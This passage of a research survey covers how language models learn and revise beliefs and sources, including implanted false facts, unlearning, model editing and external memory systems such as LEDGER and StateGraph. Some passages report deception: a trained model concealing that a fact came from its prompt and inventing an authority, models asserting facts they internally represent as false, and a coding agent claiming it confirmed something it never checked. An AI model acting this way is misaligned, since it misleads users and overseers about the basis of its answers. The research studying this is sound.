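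When the identifier followed every sentence in training, the model's first choice of source was right for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. A single identifier at the start or end of the document worked poorly, unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a single identifier becomes tied to the whole document instead of to the separate facts in it. Each fact in their study belonged to only one document, so they did not test facts with several possible sources.

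Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to real text and used titles as identifiers. When they only added the title to the end of each passage, just 2.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's citations on questions about scientific papers named the right paper. This rose to 32.6% when the training data also included generated questions and answers that used the titles. Some of the questions were about what a named document said, and others required the model to cite the documents behind its answer. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93.0% for its answers to the questions about scientific papers and zero for its citations. The comparison is a little unfair, because Huang and colleagues could restrict Qwen to real titles but could not do the same for GPT-4.1.

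They also measured how often models could name a document from its full text, and from a question together with the model's own answer:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | From the full text | From the question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Title after each passage | 27.0% | 7.8% |
| The same, repeated many more times | 74.6% | 6.0% |
| Generated questions and answers added | 95.2% | 54.2% |

Repetition taught the model which title follows which text, but did not help it cite. A model could also score well by guessing which title sounds right for an answer. Guessing seems to help somewhat, since 56% of citations were correct when the title was easiest to guess. But 40% were correct even when many other titles resembled the answer more closely, so the model had learned real links between facts and titles.

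The training pairs a title with a claim even when the model had already learned the claim from another source. A correct title, like any correct citation, therefore shows only that the document supports the answer.

### A trace of when a fact arrived

Models keep some information about when they learned a fact, without any special training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about famous people, identified by meaningless aliases so that earlier training offered no clues. Linear probes on the model's activations distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy on aliases not used to train the probes. After further training, the model could report an alias's training stage with about 80% accuracy.

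The trace changes with repeated or longer training, so it doesn't reliably show when a model learned something. Training on an old set again moved that set to the "most recent" end of the scale, and training on one set for three times as long moved it in the same direction. After 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, the probes' accuracy fell to about 63%. The trace resembles the cues people use to judge where a memory came from, and it can mislead as those cues do. A model trained many times on an old forum post might treat it as newer than the museum's latest page.

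### Learning which sources to trust

During training, a model could also learn more from reliable documents than from unreliable ones, even if it couldn't name the sources later. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with statements that an alias stood for a famous person. One random string of letters marked statements that agreed with the other training examples, and another marked statements that never did. They then trained the model on statements about new aliases, each marked with one of the two strings, with no other examples to check them against. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable string.

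The effect was small, and in the first stage the model had partly absorbed the unreliable statements too. Oddly, when asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with a string it had never seen than with the reliable one. *Taken out of context* (2023) found something similar with two fictitious news outlets. Models learned to answer like the outlet whose claims other training examples more often supported.

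Ordinary signs of credibility seem to matter less than the random strings did. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of generated documents that presented a false claim as true. Attributing the claim to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no difference to how far the model believed it. The random strings were a perfect guide to reliability and the only one available, whereas a university's name appears beside both true and false claims, so a model learns less from it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that even when a document is in their context, models may recognise its source as unreliable and use it anyway.

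### Claims labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that each began with a warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened belief only in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. When the researchers asked models whether these documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the warning.

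A likely explanation is that training rewards the model for predicting the false sentence whatever the first line says, and the warning is no longer in the prompt when a user asks about the claim. The model keeps the claim but loses the status that a belief record would store with it.

One kind of label did keep a model from adopting false facts. Slocum and colleagues turned the documents into chats and began each with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. Without that instruction, the trained model answered correctly. It had apparently learned only how to answer when told to pretend.

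Labels may also last longer if they appear beside each claim. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained on text in which symbols mark individual claims as confident or doubtful. In models above about 300 million parameters, answers were less accurate when doubt symbols dominated the reasoning, so the symbols were a usable sign of how reliable the model's own output was. This doesn't show that a doubt symbol in training keeps a model from believing a false claim.

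### How firmly models hold implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues judged how well a fact had been implanted by whether the model used it in related tasks, kept it under challenge and represented it internally like other knowledge. In one case, they taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also had another model argue against the false claim for four turns.

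Plausible facts generally passed these tests, but belief appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Longer reasoning made little difference, and models changed position partway through at most 10% of the time. Larger models held the facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. Models held facts that contradicted basic knowledge less firmly. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could call the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

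The models were also poor at identifying which of their beliefs were new. When told that they had recently learned something false, they seldom named it in a single reply. In versions where they sometimes did, they named the implanted fact about as often when told that what they had learned was true, so they were probably just reporting whatever they could recall most easily.

Training can even stop a model from reporting a source that it would otherwise report correctly. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put a false fact in a marked field of the prompt. When Qwen3-8B went along with the fact, it almost always said that the prompt was the source. They then trained it on documents about thousands of other false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the same field. On simple questions about new facts, which were still given in the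 prompt, the share of responses that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. In one published answer, the model invented an authority for the claim and dismissed the truth as outdated.

### Withdrawing a learned fact

When the museum takes down its page, a truth maintenance system marks the page OUT and relabels whatever depended on it. The equivalent for a trained model is *unlearning*, which means removing either a source or a fact that the model learned. To remove a source exactly, a developer would have to retrain the model without it, and the model would still output six if the phone call were also in the data. If the developer instead trains the model not to output six, the answer disappears however many other sources support it. De Kleer's label $\{\{\text{page}\}, \{\text{call}\}\}$ records that the call alone is enough to support the answer, so the answer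 should survive the loss of the page, but the weights contain no equivalent record.

Models can also fail to draw conclusions from a fact changed by *model editing*, which directly alters selected weights so that the model's representation of a subject leads to a new answer. Slocum and colleagues tried a leading method, AlphaEdit, on 24 false facts, breaking each into single-sentence claims. The edited models often picked up one aspect or consequence of the new fact but failed to apply it in related tasks. Making many more edits for each claim did not consistently improve the results.

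Training on documents did teach models a fact's consequences, but the standard recipe used 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, per fact. Paraphrases of a single account were enough for direct questions, but models needed many different kinds of document to learn the indirect consequences. The documents have to repeatedly state connections that a truth maintenance system would store as a handful of justifications.

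Someone also has to decide what those connections are, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. To settle such questions, Slocum and colleagues wrote a detailed background story for each fact. Justifications would not settle them, but they would show which conclusions need to be rechecked.

A model doesn't need to store the reason for a conclusion that it works out each time it answers. If it recalls when the museum closes and then decides whether the 5:30 bus leaves enough time, a new closing time can change its answer. Missing justifications matter most when the model learned the conclusion separately, for example from a travel guide that recommends the 5:30 bus, because it may keep recommending that bus after the closing time changes.

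The old fact may also survive its replacement. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts from recent news. They measured what was left of the truth with a truth probe:

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the probe's average score for statements of each version and $\sigma$ is the spread of its scores on unrelated prompts. A positive $m$ means that the probe still ranks the true version higher. All the models asserted the false version, but $m$ varied widely, and models with a higher $m$ gave more harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

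How the researchers taught the false fact affected both $m$ and misalignment. In one version, they generated the training answers by telling a model to assert the fact and never admit that it was false. In the other, they described a world in which the fact was true. They removed these instructions before training and trained only on the answers. The second version usually brought $m$ below zero, and it produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Misalignment was lower even at the same value of $m$, so the surviving belief cannot fully explain it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that the misalignment arises when a model asserts one thing while representing another. A developer who corrects a model's outdated fact could create the same mismatch, because the model cannot distinguish a true update that contradicts what it learned earlier from a false one.

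## Keeping the record of sources outside the model

A developer can keep facts in an ordinary program instead of correcting them in a model's weights. The model turns incoming text into entries, the program applies fixed rules to those entries, and the model writes its answer from what the program returns. Recent systems differ mainly in how much of the belief record the program holds.

### A list of commitments for each speaker

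The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed keeping a *commitment store* for each person in a dialogue, a public list of what that person has claimed and not taken back. Nobody has to guess what the speakers privately believe. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built such stores for debates about British politics between people and language models. One call to a model labels each sentence as one of six moves, and further calls update the stores:

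| Move | Example | Change to the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The museum closes at six" | Adds the claim |
| Since | "Its page lists six" (in reply to "Why?") | Adds the reason |
| Concede | "I accept that it closes at six" | Adds the other speaker's claim |
| Retract | "I take back what I said about six" | Removes the claim |
| Why, question | "Why six?" | None |

A debate ends when one side concedes the other's opening claim or retracts its own. Across 192 debates, a human had the best results, although crowd workers found all nine versions of the models more persuasive than any of the 13 people. The results are an imperfect measure of logic because each model judged whether it had conceded.

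The labels were often wrong. On 60 test sentences, three models had F1 scores of about 0.60 to 0.62, averaged over the six moves. In many of the errors, the models confused "why" with "question", which doesn't affect the stores because neither move changes them. But when Robinson and colleagues left both moves out of the test, GPT-4o, the best of the three, still scored only 0.74 to 0.76. If the model misses a retraction, the store keeps listing a claim the speaker has withdrawn. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors.

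A commitment store records who made each claim, but it records who holds the belief only if the stored sentence keeps words like "Ana thinks". It also doesn't link claims to each other, so if the user takes back the reason for a conclusion, the conclusion stays in the store.

### Memories with sources and dates

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations also has to separate what it observed from what it concluded. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) divides the assistant's memory into facts about the world, its own actions, its opinions, and summaries of people and things. Entries record when an event happened and when someone mentioned it, and opinions also have a confidence score. On LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories, a 20-billion-parameter model answered 83.6% of questions correctly with this memory, compared with 39.0% when it was given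 the whole history instead.

The memory also combines four kinds of search, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the division itself. It has no category for reported claims, so it would presumably store Ana's opinion as a fact about Ana.

In *LEDGER*, Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) tested the use of sources more directly. Their program ranks user messages, tool results and code changes highest, then documents, then the assistant's own messages. A model extracts the value of some property, such as which database a service uses. If the new value's source ranks at least as high as the current value's source, the new value replaces the current one, and the program keeps the dates when the old value held. If the source ranks lower, the program records the new value as disputed and never shows it to the model that answers questions.

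The test used simulated coding projects and 512 questions. In 67 of these, a document or a guess by the assistant had contradicted a more trusted source. The answering model got 31 of the 67 right when it read the whole history and 62 when it read LEDGER's entries. Over all the questions, accuracy was 82.1% with the history and 90.9% with LEDGER. On projects not used in development, the gap was smaller, with 83.3% for the history and 88.2% for LEDGER. The simulation ranked sources the same way LEDGER does, so these figures show that the program follows its ranking but don't test whether the ranking is right.

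LEDGER scored only 41.0% on LongMemEval, against 74.8% for the full history, because many questions depend on details the model never extracted. Adding a search over the original messages raised its score to 74.8%, using about 1% as much text as the full history.

LEDGER can delete a fact, but it cannot withdraw a source without deleting the fact. If the assistant deleted the museum's page, the program would erase every closing time on record, including the one the phone call supports. This is right if the user wants the assistant to forget something, but wrong if only one of two sources has failed.

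### A justification graph built from sentences

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes StateGraph, which records what each conclusion depends on. A model extracts statements from the conversation, marks each as direct or reported, and proposes links between them. It then tests each link by checking whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise failed and nothing else changed. The link is *strict* if the conclusion would no longer hold, and *weak* if the premise helps but the conclusion could hold without it.

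By these rules, the museum example would go as follows:

1. The page arrives, and the model extracts a closing time of six. Nothing else supports six yet, so the link from the page is strict. The 5:30 arrival in turn has a strict link from the closing time.
2. The transcript of the phone call arrives. The closing time would now survive without the call, because the page supports it, so the link from the call is weak.
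3. The museum withdraws the page. The program follows the strict link to the closing time, and the model looks for support that does not come from the page. It finds the call, so the closing time and the 5:30 arrival both stay current.
4. The staff member says she was thinking of another building. The closing time has no support left, but the link from the call is weak, so the program marks it only as uncertain. Changes spread only through strict links, so the 5:30 arrival stays current.

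Doyle's system would mark both conclusions OUT at the last step, because it rechecks which justifications are valid. StateGraph relies on a judgment made about the call while the page still existed. Retesting the link after the page was gone would fix this.

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 short cases they had written, using one model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Only four of the cases included a second, independent source like the phone call. They scored how well each version found the conclusions that had lost their support, and how often it made the two possible errors:

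| Version | F1 | Sound conclusions withdrawn | Unsupported conclusions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 79.5% | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Without the test of each link | 65.9% | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| Without the search for other support | 68.2% | 21.0% | 10.0% |
| Without passing changes along the graph | 45.6% | 7.0% | 58.0% |
| No graph, only the model and the full history | 46.7% | 29.0% | 42.0% |

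The graph helped most with long chains. For conclusions three or more steps away from the change, the complete system scored 75.1%, while the model with only the history scored 25.7%. The samples are small, and the researchers did not record how many times they ran each version.

### The wrong claim or the wrong holder

Fixed rules can make an extraction error worse. Suppose the user tells an assistant with LEDGER's rules that Ana thinks the museum closes at five, and the model extracts only "closes at five". The value passes LEDGER's check because "five" appears in the message. LEDGER ranks the user above the museum's page, so Ana's opinion replaces the page's time of six as the current closing time.

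Existing products, including mem0 and LangMem, make similar errors. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave both a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Both rewrote it as a plain fact about Alice in every trial. A store that kept the original wording never did so.

Extraction prompts can encourage this. One prompt in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) tells the model to extract facts that make sense on their own and to treat any text without speaker labels as a factual source. That would include a web page that quoted Ana.

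An assistant can also mistake claims in a summary for its own findings. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that continued from a summary of its earlier session and wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something only the summariser had claimed. Keeping the original text alongside the extracted claims is one precaution. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that could choose what to do with their memories mostly kept the original episodes, and they did better than agents that had to condense them.

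### Two nodes for one claim, and missing links

A symbolic program treats two statements as the same only if they have the same node. A language model has to decide whether "The museum closes at six" and "Last exit is at 18:00" make the same claim. If it creates a node for each, withdrawing one leaves the other in place. LEDGER instructs the model to reuse existing names, but Islam and colleagues note that "inventory" and "inventory-service" would still become separate properties.

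The opposite error is to merge two different claims. Before adding a claim to a commitment store, Robinson and colleagues' program asks a model whether the store already contains something "semantically similar". Suppose the store contains "The museum closes at five" and the user corrects it to "The museum closes at six". The two claims are similar in most respects. If the model answers yes, the program discards the correction.

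Matching errors also affect retrieval. LEDGER failed on 47 of the 512 questions, and in 20 of these the model did not match the question to the stored property. For example, it did not recognise "where does it publish its events" as a question about a message queue.

Links between claims are even harder to extract, because people rarely state them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, call their system a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language, but took the links from annotations instead of extracting them. StateGraph's first pass proposed only 62.5% of the links its annotators had marked, and the final set had an F1 of 61.7%.

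Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured the effect of missing links. In their simulations, an assistant decides whether to publish items such as software libraries, and an item becomes unsafe if anything it was built from fails. A library may have passed its check months before someone revokes a key it depends on, and the announcement mentions only the key. An assistant that remembered separate facts published 62% of the items whose fault was further up the chain of dependencies.

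Their system, Tether, stores what each passed check depended on. If any of those things fails, the program shows the check as unsettled, and the assistant can run it again. This reduced the figure to 0.3% when the links appeared in the conversation alongside the checks, but it rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% when they appeared in separate sessions. The program followed the same rule in both cases, but the model recorded fewer of the links in the second.

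### When the answer does not follow the record

A correct record does not always determine the answer. In five of LEDGER's failures, the program supplied the right entry and the answering model still declined to answer. Conversely, if the program deletes a famous museum's hours, the model may still give them from its weights.

The model may also ignore the source field. Kwon falsely told five models that Alice was an administrator and asked them to decide on her requests for access. When the claim was stated as plain fact, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference in four of the five models, and neither did attributing the claim to a forged official record. Adding "rumor has it" stopped the wrong approvals in four models and halved them in the fifth. The models responded to how confident the sentence sounded, so storing "source: user"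 beside a flat assertion may help little. A second source helped more, and the three models Kwon tested with a reliable directory to check against made no wrong approvals.

### Which guarantees survive

The rules remain as dependable as before. Islam and colleagues found that none of LEDGER's 47 failures came from a rule applied wrongly. The rules guarantee that an old value stops being current after an accepted update, if the model extracts every claim correctly and the ranking of sources is right. A program that computes support from its stored links can also guarantee that a belief is dropped when it loses its last support, and can forbid circular support.

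This guarantee weakens if a model makes part of the decision. StateGraph, for example, asks a model whether a conclusion has other support. In 7.6% of cases where a necessary premise had failed and the system had found no other support, the conclusion stayed current.

The program can also guarantee a path back to the source. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that if every entry cites an observation and the program keeps all the observations, each entry leads back to its original observation, even if the model extracted the entry incorrectly. A person can therefore open the message about Ana and see the mistake. The path does not show that the source is still current. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a genuine booking confirmation remains traceable after someone cancels the booking.

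No program can guarantee that justifications are complete when a model extracts them from conversation. Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base, records every argument for each of its assertions, according to Cyc's *Truth Maintenance System* page. It can do this because it draws the conclusions itself. A program also cannot guarantee that two wordings of a claim share a node, or that the model's answer came from the entry it cites. For a simple question, such as what time a shop closes, a developer can avoid the last problem by having the program insert the stored value and its source directly into the reply.
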